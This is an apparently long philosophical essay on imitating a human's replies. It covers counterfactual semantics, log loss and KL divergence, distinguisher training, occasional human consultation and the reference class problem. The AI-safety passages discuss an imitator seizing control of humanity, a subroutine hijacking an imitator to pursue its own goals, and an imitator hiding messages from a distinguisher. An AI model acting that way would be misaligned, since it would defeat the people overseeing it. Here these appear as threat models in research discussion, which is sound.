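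We know of no such oracle, which points to the weakness of this approach. We don't know what the second column of the table describes, and Bradley stays neutral on the question. A realist can take the column to describe features of the world, much like Stefánsson's counterfacts, while an anti-realist can treat it as a formal device for assigning truth values. If it is only a device, the 0.3 is still useful, but we shouldn't expect it to correspond to a fact about Ana.

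Moritz Schulz's *Counterfactuals and Arbitrariness* has a similar aim but stays closer to the standard theory, on which the consequent must hold in *all* the relevant worlds where the antecedent is true. Schulz requires it to hold in only one of them, selected arbitrarily. *Counterfactuals and Probability* (Andreas 2018), a review of Schulz's book of the same name, explains the idea with a lottery. The lottery has 1,000 tickets, only one of which wins, and Schulz didn't buy a ticket. "If I had bought a ticket, it would have lost" is false on the standard theory, because he wins in one of the relevant worlds. If one of 1,000 equally weighted worlds is selected arbitrarily, the sentence has a 99.9% probability of being true.

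When the worlds aren't equally likely, Schulz weights them by their chances given the antecedent. Stalnaker, by contrast, responded to ties by listing the acceptable selection functions without weighting them. If the weights are 0.1 for the worlds where Ana approves, 0.3 for those where she refuses and 0.6 for those where she asks for more information, "she would refuse" has a probability of 0.3.

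Andreas asks what this arbitrary choice is supposed to be. Schulz prefers to think there is a fact about which world it selects, though nobody can find out. Schulz believes that people who doubt this can use supervaluations instead, but Andreas argues that they can't. If a sentence must be true on every possible choice, then we again know that the lottery sentence isn't true. If it only has to be true on one, then "it would have lost" and "it would have won" are both true.

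Andreas also worries that a real choice would introduce a hidden determinism. When the antecedent is true, the selected world is the actual one, so anyone who knew how the choice works could predict everything, including when a radioactive atom will decay. But perhaps the choice selects the actual world only because of what happens in it. In that case the choice doesn't determine the decay in advance, just as a true sentence about next June doesn't determine whether Ana goes on holiday.

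### Only near-certainties are true

Leitgeb avoids hidden facts by taking "Ana would refuse" to be true when her chance of refusing, given the request, is very high. This is an ordinary proposition about chances, so Dan can have a credence in it. He is certain that the chance was 0.3 or 0.6, neither of which is close to 1, so his credence that the sentence is true is 0.

On Leitgeb's view, Dan can keep the 0.45. Leitgeb thinks a counterfactual has both a degree of belief that it is true and a degree of acceptability. The degree of acceptability is the average from Skyrms's thesis. The two are equal if every chance is 0 or 1, but can differ otherwise. The triviality proof then shows only that they are different quantities. Leitgeb argues that the difference normally doesn't affect whether someone should assert a counterfactual, but it matters a lot when the chances are as far from 1 as Ana's.

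Under his rule, what happens when a conditional's "if" part comes true also doesn't determine whether the conditional is true. If the system asks Ana and she refuses, "if it asked her, she would refuse" can still be false, because her chance of refusing was only 0.3. Conversely, it can be true that the butcher would sell a customer some meat if asked, even though a customer asks and the butcher unexpectedly says no.

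Leitgeb intends a threshold close to 1, and with that threshold none of Ana's three replies is what she would have done. If any chance above 1/2 were enough, it would be true that she would ask for more information, since her chance of doing so is 0.6 on Ben's view. But if the system made two independent requests, it would be true of each that she would ask for more information, and false that she would do so both times, because the chance of that is $0.6^2 = 0.36$.

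### What the imitator can do without

An imitator that samples needs only $p(a \mid s)$, a probability for each reply in the situation it faces. It looks up or computes these probabilities, draws a reply and sends it. It never needs a proposition that is true if Ana would have refused, and never has to conditionalise on one. The proofs of Lewis, Schultheis and Leitgeb all rely on such a proposition, so they don't apply to the sampler.

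They do affect what its employer can say afterwards. Suppose the imitator uses Dan's probabilities of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and happens to draw a refusal. The employer tells the inquiry that this is what Ana would have done. How likely that is to be true depends on the theory:

| Account | What "Ana would have refused" expresses | Dan's credence that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Edgington | no proposition | none, though the sentence has a probability of 0.45 |
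| Schultheis | a proposition that depends on what Dan holds fixed | 0.45 |
| Bradley, Schulz | a proposition that the ordinary facts don't settle | 0.45 |
| Leitgeb | that her chance of refusing was very high | 0 |

Even on the accounts that give a probability of 0.45, the draw adds no support to the employer's claim. The imitator's random number is unconnected to Ana, so the probability that she would have refused is 0.45 before and after the draw. The employer can truthfully say that the imitator drew a refusal from a distribution that gave refusals a probability of 0.45, but this describes the method, not Ana.

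An employer who adopts Bradley's or Schulz's theory to claim a match also brings back the argument for a point target. If there is a truth about which reply Ana would have given, sampling will produce that reply less often than always sending one of the most likely replies would.

Mistaking a sample for a fact about Ana can also distort the imitator's later behaviour. Suppose the employer files the refusal among her real replies, and the imitator updates on it as Dan would if he had seen her refuse. The probability that she had read the report about the failed gate rises from 1/2 to

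$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.45} = \frac{2}{3},$$

and the probability of a refusal next time rises from 0.45 to $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.5$. Ana hasn't refused anything, and the only new information is the number that the imitator drew.

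## The case that learning a distribution removes the problem

So far, Ana's probabilities have come from her colleagues' judgement, or from chances that nobody has measured. A developer using machine learning estimates them from her recorded replies. The distribution target is attractive mainly because the developer can train and test an imitator on those replies without deciding whether any counterfactual about Ana is true.

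### Scoring a forecast of Ana's reply

Suppose contractors often ask Ana to lower the water for repairs, and the requests all look alike in the information the imitator receives. She approves 10% of them, refuses 30%, and asks for more information about the other 60%.

Log loss is the usual way to score a model that predicts her replies. Before she answers, the model gives each possible reply $a$ a probability $q(a)$. If she then sends $a$, the model's loss is $-\log q(a)$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gave her actual reply a probability of 0.6 loses 0.51 nats, one that gave it 0.1 loses 2.30, and one that gave it 0 has an infinite loss. If Ana's own probabilities are $p(a)$, the expected loss is

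$$L(q) = -\sum_a p(a) \log q(a).$$

A model that matches her probabilities has an expected loss of

$$0.1 \times 2.303 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.6 \times 0.511 \approx 0.90.$$

A more confident model might put 0.98 on asking for more information and 0.01 on each of the other replies. Its expected loss is

$$0.1 \times 4.605 + 0.3 \times 4.605 + 0.6 \times 0.020 \approx 1.85.$$

The confident model scores better whenever Ana asks for more information, but it does so much worse the other 40% of the time that its average is about twice as bad.

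No model can beat the matching one on average. The proof uses the fact that $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only when $x = 1$:

$$L(p) - L(q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \le \sum_a p(a)\left(\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} - 1\right) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

So $L(p)$ is the lowest possible expected loss, and only $q = p$ achieves it. The extra loss from using any other distribution $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$, which is about 0.96 nats for the confident model.

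*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the distribution that the outcome comes from. Log loss is one such rule. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, while Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, which is also strictly proper. Counting how often the imitator's reply matches Ana's is not strictly proper, because always asking for more information scores better than sampling from her true probabilities. A developer who counts matches is therefore training towards a point target.

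Log loss also works without Ana's probabilities, which her records never contain. Over 1,000 requests, the model's average loss has the same formula as $L(q)$, with the frequencies of her replies in place of $p$. Her 0.3 probability of refusing doesn't have to be supplied to the model, because the records contain about 300 refusals.

Ben thinks Ana's replies aren't settled in advance, and Carla thinks each one is, by something the imitator can't see. Both can accept the argument so far. They expect Ana to refuse about 30% of these requests, so they agree on which model has the lowest expected loss. The 30% depends on which details the imitator receives, but once the developer has fixed those, Ben and Carla's dispute makes no difference to training.

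### Training on answers people actually gave

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider giving an AI system the goal of doing what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. One difficulty they raise is that the system might perform brain surgery on the human to find out what the human would have done. They ask whether someone can define a *measurable* objective on which a system scores higher the better it imitates the human.

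*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an Arbital note by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, describes two candidate procedures. Both start from questions paired with a human's answers.

Taylor calls one of them "retrodiction". The imitator outputs a distribution over answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. This is log loss with the sign reversed. It works for written replies as well as for a menu of three options, because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, each given the words before it:

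$$q(a_1, \ldots, a_H \mid s) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} q(a_h \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_{h-1}).$$

The losses for the words then add up to the loss for the reply. Developers train language models on large bodies of text in the same way.

One disadvantage of retrodiction is that it's hard to tell whether a score is good in absolute terms. An average loss of 0.90 nats is the best possible if Ana's probabilities really are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but poor if a better model could have predicted nearly every reply from the same information. Taylor also points out that a machine that can efficiently imitate a person may not be able to efficiently compute a high probability for what the person did.

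In Taylor's other scheme, a second system, the "distinguisher", tries to tell whether an answer came from the imitator or from a human, and the imitator scores by fooling it. Suppose the distinguisher sees one reply to a contractor, which is equally likely to be Ana's or the imitator's. If the imitator always asks for more information, the distinguisher should attribute every approval or refusal to Ana and every request for information to the imitator. It is then right with probability

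$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.7.$$

If the imitator samples from Ana's own probabilities, even a perfect distinguisher is right only half the time. If it samples from any other distribution, a perfect distinguisher is right more often, so this scheme's target is also $p$.

The distinguisher makes some failures easier to notice. In Taylor's example, humans always solve certain Sudoku puzzles that the imitator can't, so the distinguisher can identify the imitator by checking the solutions. But it can miss other differences. If humans produce photos of cat drawings, an imitator could produce similar photos with hidden messages that the distinguisher might never find. Taylor and colleagues add that a distinguisher that can check grammar but not content will only train the imitator to write grammatical answers.

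Both schemes use answers that people actually gave, and neither requires knowing what Ana would have answered to a question nobody asked her. If the imitator can match her distribution exactly, the choice of scheme doesn't affect the target. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) makes this point about divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are. All divergences have the same best solution when an exact match is possible.

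### Is prediction all that imitation needs?

Michael Cohen thinks that learning a distribution removes the problem. In *Just Imitate Humans?* he imagines putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them text, images and videos, and recording what they type. A learning algorithm then considers a set of policies that includes the group's true policy, and picks the one that is most probable given the record. Once the designers are satisfied with the policy, they stop training and run it, perhaps in many copies and much faster than human thought.

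In the discussion below the post, Cohen says he doesn't see why an approximation of optimal sequence prediction wouldn't do what we want. Its objective is to minimise the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitator's, which is what minimising log loss does. When Taylor asks about training methods, Cohen says supervised learning is enough if it can tractably approximate ideal reasoning. He admits that this is a "non-answer", since he doesn't know how to do it in detail.

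Cohen also thinks counterfactuals are a bigger problem for systems that plan than for systems that imitate. A planner has to work out what would happen if it took actions it won't take. A predictor only has to model people in the situations they will actually be in. A predictor asked whether anything in a video looks suspicious needn't work out what the people it models would do if put in charge of espionage. This is right when the imitator and the people it models face the same kinds of situation. On the night of the flood, though, the imitator is asked to run the gates and Ana isn't, so what she would do is a counterfactual.

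Cohen and Hutter's 2025 article in *AI Magazine* bases an argument about safety on the same target. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one. They conclude that training an imitator to be indistinguishable from humans aims it at something fundamentally safe.

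This argument doesn't depend on knowing Ana's exact probabilities. Whether her chance of refusing is 0.3 or 0.5, she isn't going to take over the world, and every plausible distribution for her reflects that. Uncertainty about her distribution therefore matters much less to Cohen and Hutter than to an employer who wants to know how often the imitator should refuse.

A low log loss is weaker evidence that an imitator never does what Ana never does. If she would never send anyone her password but the model gives sending it a probability of 0.001, the extra loss is $-\log 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats per reply, which a developer could easily miss. But if she does something 1% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0, the expected loss is infinite. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, observe that KL divergence heavily penalises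 a learner for leaving out things the expert does, but has no explicit penalty for adding things the expert doesn't do.

An imitator that always gives the most likely reply never says what a person says only rarely. A commenter on Arbital points out that this omission could also be catastrophic if the rare statement is important. Log loss protects well against this kind of error.

Taking control of humanity would presumably require a long series of actions that no human would take. If each had an independent probability of 0.001, ten in a row would have a probability of $10^{-30}$. But errors with a common cause can occur together. Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter dispute involve such a cause: a subroutine that takes over the imitator's behaviour to pursue its own goals. Their conclusion therefore depends on their replies to those arguments as well as on the safety of the target.

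### When the imitator can't match the person

Paul Christiano's main objection in *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, is that most realistic systems won't be able to match a human exactly, which makes it unclear what imitating the human means. In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a human does.

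By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because it then does the same thing as the person in 5% of trials. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but never stacks them that way themselves, so a robot that always did would never match the person.

Log loss can't choose between these robots. Neither ever stacks the blocks in three seconds, so both give a probability of 0 to what the person does 95% of the time, and both have an infinite expected loss. We could instead use the *reverse* KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two distributions:

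$$\sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The reverse divergence is infinite for any robot that sometimes stacks slowly, because the person never does. For a robot that always fails, it is $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0 nats, so minimizing it selects that robot.

Ke and colleagues give an example in which the two divergences lead to different behaviour. Expert drivers avoid a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. The learner can only produce a single bell-shaped spread of steering directions with a fixed width. If it minimises KL divergence, it spreads its steering across both sides and often drives into the tree between them. If it minimises reverse KL divergence, it settles on one side and drives past safely, but leaves out half of what the experts do. Ke and colleagues prefer the second result for many tasks because it avoids crashes in this example. That is a sensible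 reason when driving, but the instruction to imitate the drivers doesn't determine which mismatch is worse.

Cohen has two replies to Christiano. The first is that a good predictor will learn every human ability it is *able* to learn. The second is that wanting the robot to finish the task regardless amounts to wanting a safe, generally capable AI. He agrees that a more capable alternative to imitation would be better if someone can show that it is safe. The second reply seems fair to me, since stacking slowly isn't an imitation of anything the person did. But the first leaves open what the imitator should do about the things it can't learn.

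An imitator that types has an advantage over the robot, because it can produce any text that Ana can. What it may lack is a setting of its parameters that gives her probabilities. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the case where such a setting exists, including for experts who behave randomly. They show that, under certain conditions, an imitator trained with log loss doesn't need more demonstrations as tasks get longer. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give a version of this result for text. Suppose there are $N$ candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and $n$ independent recorded conversations. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the model with the lowest log loss satisfies

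$$D^2 \le \frac{2 \log (N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. With a million candidates, 10,000 conversations and $\delta = 0.01$, $D$ is at most about 0.06. It follows that nothing that might happen in a conversation is more than about 6 percentage points likelier or less likely with the imitator than with Ana, however long the conversation is. But the guarantee covers conversations drawn from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. It gives no separate assurance about a rare kind of request within that mix.

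The guarantee fails if none of the candidates is exactly right. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error of the model selected by log loss can then grow in proportion to the length of the text. Even if the best candidate's squared distance from the true distribution is only 0.0001, the selected model's squared distance could be on the order of 0.1 for a text of 1,000 steps. They also prove that no method that adds up a loss for each step can avoid this growth in general. A different kind of method avoids it but requires too much computation to be practical.

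Christiano is right that an imitator that can't match the person needs a further rule for approximating them, and the choice of rule can matter a lot. But his objection doesn't show that there is nothing to match. The person stacks the blocks in 95% of trials regardless of what the robot can do, and we can describe how the robot falls short only because we know that distribution.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests a partial solution in which the human does the task in a way that is easy to imitate. The person could stack the blocks in ten seconds, giving the robot a successful example to match. Cohen doubts that this improves on ordinary imitation, but it would at least help with the blocks, by changing the person's behaviour to suit the robot.

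### Asking Ana once in a while

The imitator still has no data about requests that Ana never receives. Christiano proposes, in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, letting her receive a few of them. Each time a system needs human feedback, it tosses a coin that lands heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, the system consults the human. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say if the coin had landed heads, and uses that prediction to decide what to do. Christiano includes the occasional real consultations to give the predictor "a concrete experiment" to predict.

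This gives the antecedent an actual meaning. "If the system asked Ana" now means that the coin lands heads, someone shows her the request along with certain background information, and she has a set time to reply. This happens repeatedly, and the employer can record her answer each time. The system needs only a conditional probability,

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid s \text{ and heads}).$$

The coin avoids the problem that arose when the AI system chose which engineers to approach. As long as the predictor can't predict how the coin will land, heads is no evidence about her mood or about whether she has read the report on the failed gate. So her replies when it lands heads are a fair sample of how she would reply if the system always consulted her.

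The coin also lets the employer test the imitator by recording the imitator's probabilities before each toss and computing its log loss whenever Ana answers. Because the coin selects those cases at random, the average loss is an unbiased estimate of the imitator's loss over all the requests, including kinds that weren't in her original logs.

The main difficulty is getting enough data. Consulting her on 0.001% of requests takes ten million requests on average to get 100 consultations. Even then, an estimate that she refuses 30% of the time has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. At 1%, it takes only 10,000 requests, but no dam gets 10,000 requests from AI systems to take over its gates during a flood. Christiano answers that many similar systems can share data, and that a capable predictor can use indirect evidence. For example, if someone says "Please be careful with those boxes",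 we can expect them to object to a plan that involves dropping them.

Consulting Ana so rarely might also change how she answers. *Humans get different counterfactuals* raises this worry about any method that relies on very improbable events. When such an event happens, people might conclude that their models of the world are wrong, and behave strangely. If Ana knows that the system consults her once in 100,000 requests, she might take the consultation as a sign of trouble and refuse. The employer would then have accurate data about how she replies when consulted, but not when running the dam is her ordinary job.

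On the night of the flood, nobody can reach her even if the coin lands heads. Christiano allows the human to give feedback long after the system has acted, so the employer could show her the request a week later, without telling her how the flood ended. Under this proposal, the target is her later reply, so that reply doesn't have to settle what she would have said on the night. The employer may even prefer this target, since she is rested and has time to think when she replies.

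The case for learning a distribution therefore shows that the imitator has a distribution to match if some procedure puts situations to Ana and records her replies, and the imitator's situations come from the same source. Expected log loss is lowest at that distribution, whether or not there is a single reply she would have given to any request she didn't see. The target is well defined wherever the employer can collect her responses. For the request on the night of the flood, it is well defined only once the employer can put that request to her and has decided that the answer she gives then is the one to imitate.

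## The case that the indeterminacy returns in the choice of distribution

Ana's employer can have the imitator match a probability distribution over her replies without knowing which reply she would have given. But if several distributions are equally good candidates for hers, the indeterminacy about her reply has been replaced by indeterminacy about which distribution is hers.

### Briefed and unbriefed

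Ana was off duty on the night of the flood. If she had been on duty, she would have started her shift with a handover from a colleague. The colleague might have briefed her on the new AI system, explaining what it does, who tested it and how it has performed at other dams. Suppose her chances depend on the briefing like this:

| Reply | Ana briefed | Ana unbriefed | Average, with a weight of 0.8 on "briefed" | Average, with a weight of 0.4 on "briefed" |
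|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Ask for more information | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Refuse | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If $w$ is the weight on "briefed", the probability of a refusal is

$$0.20w + 0.70(1 - w).$$

A weight of 0.8 gives refusal a probability of $0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30$, and the rest of that column matches the probabilities we started with. A weight of 0.4 gives $0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50$, which makes refusal her most likely reply. Refusal becomes the most likely reply when $w$ falls below $7/15$, or about 0.47. Ana reacts to a briefing in the same way whichever weight we use.

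Sometimes there is a right weight. If the colleague who does the handover mentions new systems four times in five, at random, 0.8 is a chance, and we can average over it as we did for the men of Keilah. If Dan doesn't know whether someone briefed Ana last week, his weight is a credence about a fact, like his 0.5 for whether she had read the report on the failed gate.

But suppose either of two colleagues could have done the handover. One always briefs people on new systems and the other never does, and nobody drew up a rota for a shift Ana wasn't working. Then, as with Fred's two surgeons, no chance process would have chosen between them, and there may be no hidden fact about which colleague it would have been. Robert Adams's "probably" applies only given circumstances that would definitely have obtained, and here neither colleague would definitely have done the handover.

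Leitgeb (2009), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals*, gives two reasons why a true counterfactual might have exceptions, which are that the world may be chancy and that the antecedent may be imprecise or underspecified. He uses a single conditional probability for both. Lewis's theory seems to imply that if someone shorter than 1.90 metres were at least 1.90 metres tall, they would be *exactly* 1.90 metres tall, because that is the smallest change. A probability measure can avoid this strange result by spreading the possibilities over greater heights too, but something has to determine how much probability goes to 1.91 metres and how much to 1.99. Leitgeb takes the probabilities to be chances by default, and adds that context and time constrain them. Context might determine the weights if the inquiry is about how well the staff do handovers, but it is less likely to if people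 are just wondering what Ana would have done.

### Saying which situation is meant

The designers can reply that they will specify the situation. If they add "Ana has read the system's two-page data sheet" to the description, and reading it amounts to being briefed, the target is 0.12, 0.68 and 0.20, and they no longer need a weight. A natural choice is to aim at what Ana would do with the same documents the imitator has when the request arrives.

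Specifying the circumstances helps a distribution target more than a point target. Suppose the designers specify the briefing, the shift and the wording of the request. If Ana's reply is a matter of chance, there may still be no single reply she would give, but each possible reply can now have a definite probability.

The designers can't specify every detail, such as whether an enthusiast for the system or a sceptic gives the briefing. If an enthusiast would lower Ana's chance of refusing to 0.12 and a sceptic would raise it to 0.28, the designers must also weight the two kinds of briefing, and 0.20 is right only if they are equally likely. The designers can keep adding details until the ones they have left out hardly matter. If those could only move the chance of a refusal between 0.19 and 0.21, a target of 0.20 is wrong by at most one refusal in a hundred requests, which few employers would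 worry about. If the employer can put the specified situation to Ana, they can check whether the designers have reached that point by occasionally consulting her.

A more serious limit is that specifying the situation is partly a decision about how the imitator should behave. Ana approves six times as often when briefed as when unbriefed, so a designer who wants more approvals could brief the imagined Ana thoroughly and still truthfully say that the imitator copies her. The specification gives the imitator a definite target, but the designers need a separate reason to think it is the right one. They have one if the imitator is covering for an engineer who would have had the data sheet, but not if Ana would never have seen it, because the imitator would then be copying someone better prepared than she would have been.

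### Which Ana?

The description of the person can also be incomplete. Ana has worked at the dam for ten years, and her replies depend on her age, how tired she is and how much time she has to prepare. Suppose she refused 15% of requests in her first five years and 45% in the last five, with the same number of requests in each period. Her refusal rate over the ten years is then 30%, but that wasn't her rate in either period.

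This is an example of the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek says the problem arises when we want to assign a probability to something that we can classify in several ways, and the probability changes with the classification. Philosophers usually treat it as a problem for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies within some class of cases, and many think it refutes that view. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations of probability also face it, including those that treat probabilities as physical tendencies or as degrees of belief.

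The AI system's request belongs to several classes in Ana's records, since it comes from a stranger and during high water. Suppose she refused 20% of requests from strangers and 60% of requests during high water, but never received a request from a stranger during high water. Her records are then compatible with any refusal rate for that combination, from 0% to 100%.

A statistical model can still produce a number, but only by making an assumption about how the two features combine. Suppose she refuses 30% of all requests. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, being a stranger lowers the probability by 0.1 and high water raises it by 0.3, which gives 0.50. If each feature instead multiplies the *odds* of a refusal, the odds are

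$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.2/0.8}{0.3/0.7} \times \frac{0.6/0.4}{0.3/0.7} = 0.875,$$

which is a probability of about 0.47. Here the two assumptions nearly agree, but nothing in the records guarantees that either is right.

One response is to treat the probability as a credence, which Dan can base on everything he knows about Ana instead of choosing a single class. Jonathan Fuller argues that probabilities for individual cases should be credences, partly because this avoids some important problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller has misidentified the real issue, which is deciding which objective considerations to rely on. Even if Dan calls his 0.5 a credence, he still has to decide how much weight to give the high water and how much to give the stranger.

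Someone who believes in objective chances might say that frequencies are only evidence of them, and that Ana, in her exact condition at midnight, would have had a single probability of refusing, however anyone classified the request. I think this is right for a real request made at a real time. But in the imagined case we first have to say what condition she is in, so the second problem turns into the first.

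Hájek favours treating conditional probability as basic. On this approach, we can stop looking for a single probability that Ana refuses and give only her probability relative to a description. The 15% and the 45% are then consistent, because they are relative to different descriptions. But we still have to choose which description the imitator should use, and we can often do so by considering its purpose. If it covers for Ana when she is away, the employer presumably wants her as she is this month, on a normal shift. If it exists to give the best-considered answer, the employer may prefer a rested Ana who has had a week to think. No fact about Ana makes either version the correct one to imitate.

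Choosing a more specific version of Ana also leaves fewer records to learn from. If she refuses 45% of the time, an estimate from 100 recent replies has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but an estimate from four replies from the last month has a standard error of about 25 points.

The problem is less serious for requests that Ana often receives. Suppose two models make different assumptions, and for 400 requests that arrived at night, one gives refusals an average probability of 0.3 and the other 0.5. Whatever the true rate is, at least one model is off by 0.1 or more on average. With 400 replies, the standard error is about 0.025, so the employer can usually tell which model to correct. Large disagreements can persist only where there are too few replies to check, which includes the night of the flood but not most of the imitator's work.

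### When the request has probability zero

Suppose that before the flood no system at any dam could send such a request, and that everyone's model of future requests gave it a probability of 0. The formula for conditional probability then divides by zero, as it did with the card that turned out to be black. With the card, we could use the probabilities from before anyone looked, but that doesn't help here if the request's probability was 0 at every earlier time.

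A probability of 0 doesn't always mean that something is impossible. Hájek observes that a radium atom has a chance of 0 of decaying at any one exact time, yet when it decays, it does so at some exact time. Likewise, the water can be at an exact height that had a probability of 0 when the request arrives. This is usually harmless, because the designers can use a small range, such as 12.30 to 12.31 metres, which has a positive probability. A kind of request that the model excludes altogether is harder to deal with.

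Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, extended probability theory to cover conditions we know to be false. His example is the belief that Kennedy would very probably have won the 1964 election if nobody had assassinated him. The usual definition gives no conditional probability here. Nobody could settle a bet on the belief either, but Stalnaker says this is a fact about bets, not about rational belief.

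He starts with conditional probabilities instead of defining them as ratios. A person then has a whole set of hypothetical states of knowledge, one for each thing they might suppose, together with the probabilities they would have in that state. He based this on a system of Karl Popper's, and philosophers now call such functions Popper functions. Their main rules are:

- $P(X \mid X) = 1$.
- Given any $X$ that isn't impossible, the probabilities obey the ordinary laws.
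- $P(X \text{ and } Y \mid Z) = P(X \mid Z) \times P(Y \mid X \text{ and } Z)$.
- If $X$ and $Y$ are each certain given the other, then everything has the same probability given $X$ as it has given $Y$.

An ordinary probability is a probability given something trivially true. When $P(s)$ is above 0, the multiplication rule gives back the familiar ratio. When $P(s)$ is 0, the same rule says only that

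$$0 = 0 \times P(\text{refuse} \mid s).$$

This holds whether the probability of a refusal is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.99. Stalnaker points out that in such cases the conditional probability can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the ordinary probabilities are. He requires only that the hypothetical state include the supposition and be coherent. He doesn't present the rules as a way to find the values, and compares them to logic, which doesn't provide criteria for truth.

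The rules do connect some values to others. Suppose a Popper function already gives a refusal 0.20 if Ana is briefed and 0.70 if she isn't. Then

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid s) = 0.20\,P(\text{briefed} \mid s) + 0.70\,P(\text{unbriefed} \mid s),$$

so the answer must lie between 0.20 and 0.70. But $P(\text{briefed} \mid s)$ is the weight $w$ again, and the rules allow it to be anything from 0 to 1.

The conditional chance may not even have a value. Hájek objects that nothing guarantees that a Popper function covers every antecedent. He argues that whether the chances extend to a given antecedent is a question for metaphysics, which the rules can't answer. He doubts, for example, that there is a definite value for the chance that someone else would have killed Kennedy if Oswald hadn't. Oswald might have missed, or joined the Secret Service, or never existed, and it isn't clear that these possibilities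 together have any definite chance of leading to another killer. Hájek has similar doubts about what a fair coin would do if its chance of heads were 1. "If Ana trusted machines more than she does, she would approve" resembles the coin example, because it changes the dispositions that her actual chances depend on.

A developer may feel that none of this matters, because the imitator never divides by the probability of a request. It takes the request as input and calculates a probability for each reply directly, so it has a number even for requests that the developer thought impossible. But training puts no direct pressure on that number. If $L_s(q)$ is the expected log loss on request $s$, the expected loss over all requests is

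$$\sum_s P(s)\,L_s(q).$$

A request with probability 0 adds nothing to the expected loss as long as its own loss is finite. Two imitators that agree on every other request can therefore assign completely different probabilities to the responses to this one and still have the same expected loss.

Stalnaker suggests a better reply when he distinguishes superficial facts from entrenched ones. When we suppose something contrary to what we know, we easily give up superficial facts, but we keep entrenched facts under many such suppositions. It is a superficial fact that Ana was off duty, but it may be an entrenched fact that she always finds out who is responsible before she gives up control of anything, if this fits with everything else we know about her. An engineer can use well-established generalisations in the same way to work out how a wall would behave under a load it had no chance of ever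 bearing. From entrenched facts about Ana, we could conclude that she would rarely approve, but we are less likely to be able to tell whether she would refuse 30% or 50% of the time.

### Chances in a deterministic world

If the complete physical state $x$ fixes Ana's reply $F(x)$, a figure like 0.3 has to come from considering many states at once. Since there are infinitely many, we can't count them, so we need a measure $\mu$, a rule that says how much weight each set of states has. Treating $s$ as the set of states that fit the description of the situation, we get

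$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(\text{states in } s \text{ where } F(x) = a)}{\mu(\text{all states in } s)}.$$

Different measures can give different answers, even when each seems fair. Suppose an alarm will sound four minutes after the request appears. Ana will ask for more information if she has finished reading by then, and otherwise the alarm will make her refuse. The request is 600 words long, and she reads between 100 and 300 words a minute, so she needs between two and six minutes.

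If we spread the weight evenly over the possible reading *times*, she refuses with probability

$$\frac{6 - 4}{6 - 2} = 0.5.$$

If we spread it evenly over the possible reading *speeds*, she refuses whenever she reads fewer than 150 words a minute, which has probability

$$\frac{150 - 100}{300 - 100} = 0.25.$$

The states and the laws are the same in both calculations. Just saying "treat all the possibilities equally" doesn't determine which to use.

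It is also unclear which states to include. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws together guaranteed that Ana wouldn't be at her terminal. List (2022), in *Special-science counterfactuals*, describes two common ways of imagining that things went differently. Lewis suggested a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws, while others suppose that the initial conditions were different. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, sees a problem with each. If someone had chosen differently, it seems that no law would have been broken and that the universe wouldn't have started differently, but standard theories have to reject at least one of these claims. Gallow proposes a theory meant to keep both.

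The choice can affect Ana's distribution. If a small miracle just before midnight brings her to the terminal, she might have been awake all day. If the past is different and the rota has her name on it, she might have slept in the afternoon. If tiredness affects her reply, the two sets of states give different probabilities, even if everyone agrees how to weight the states within each.

Sometimes the choice of distribution hardly matters. On a roulette wheel with equal red and black pockets, a slight increase in the speed of the spin changes the result from red to black and back many times, so each colour takes up half of every small range of speeds. We therefore don't need to know exactly how the croupier's speeds are distributed to estimate the probability of red. If neighbouring bands of speeds differ in probability by no more than 1%, the probability of red is within about a quarter of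 a percentage point of 0.5.

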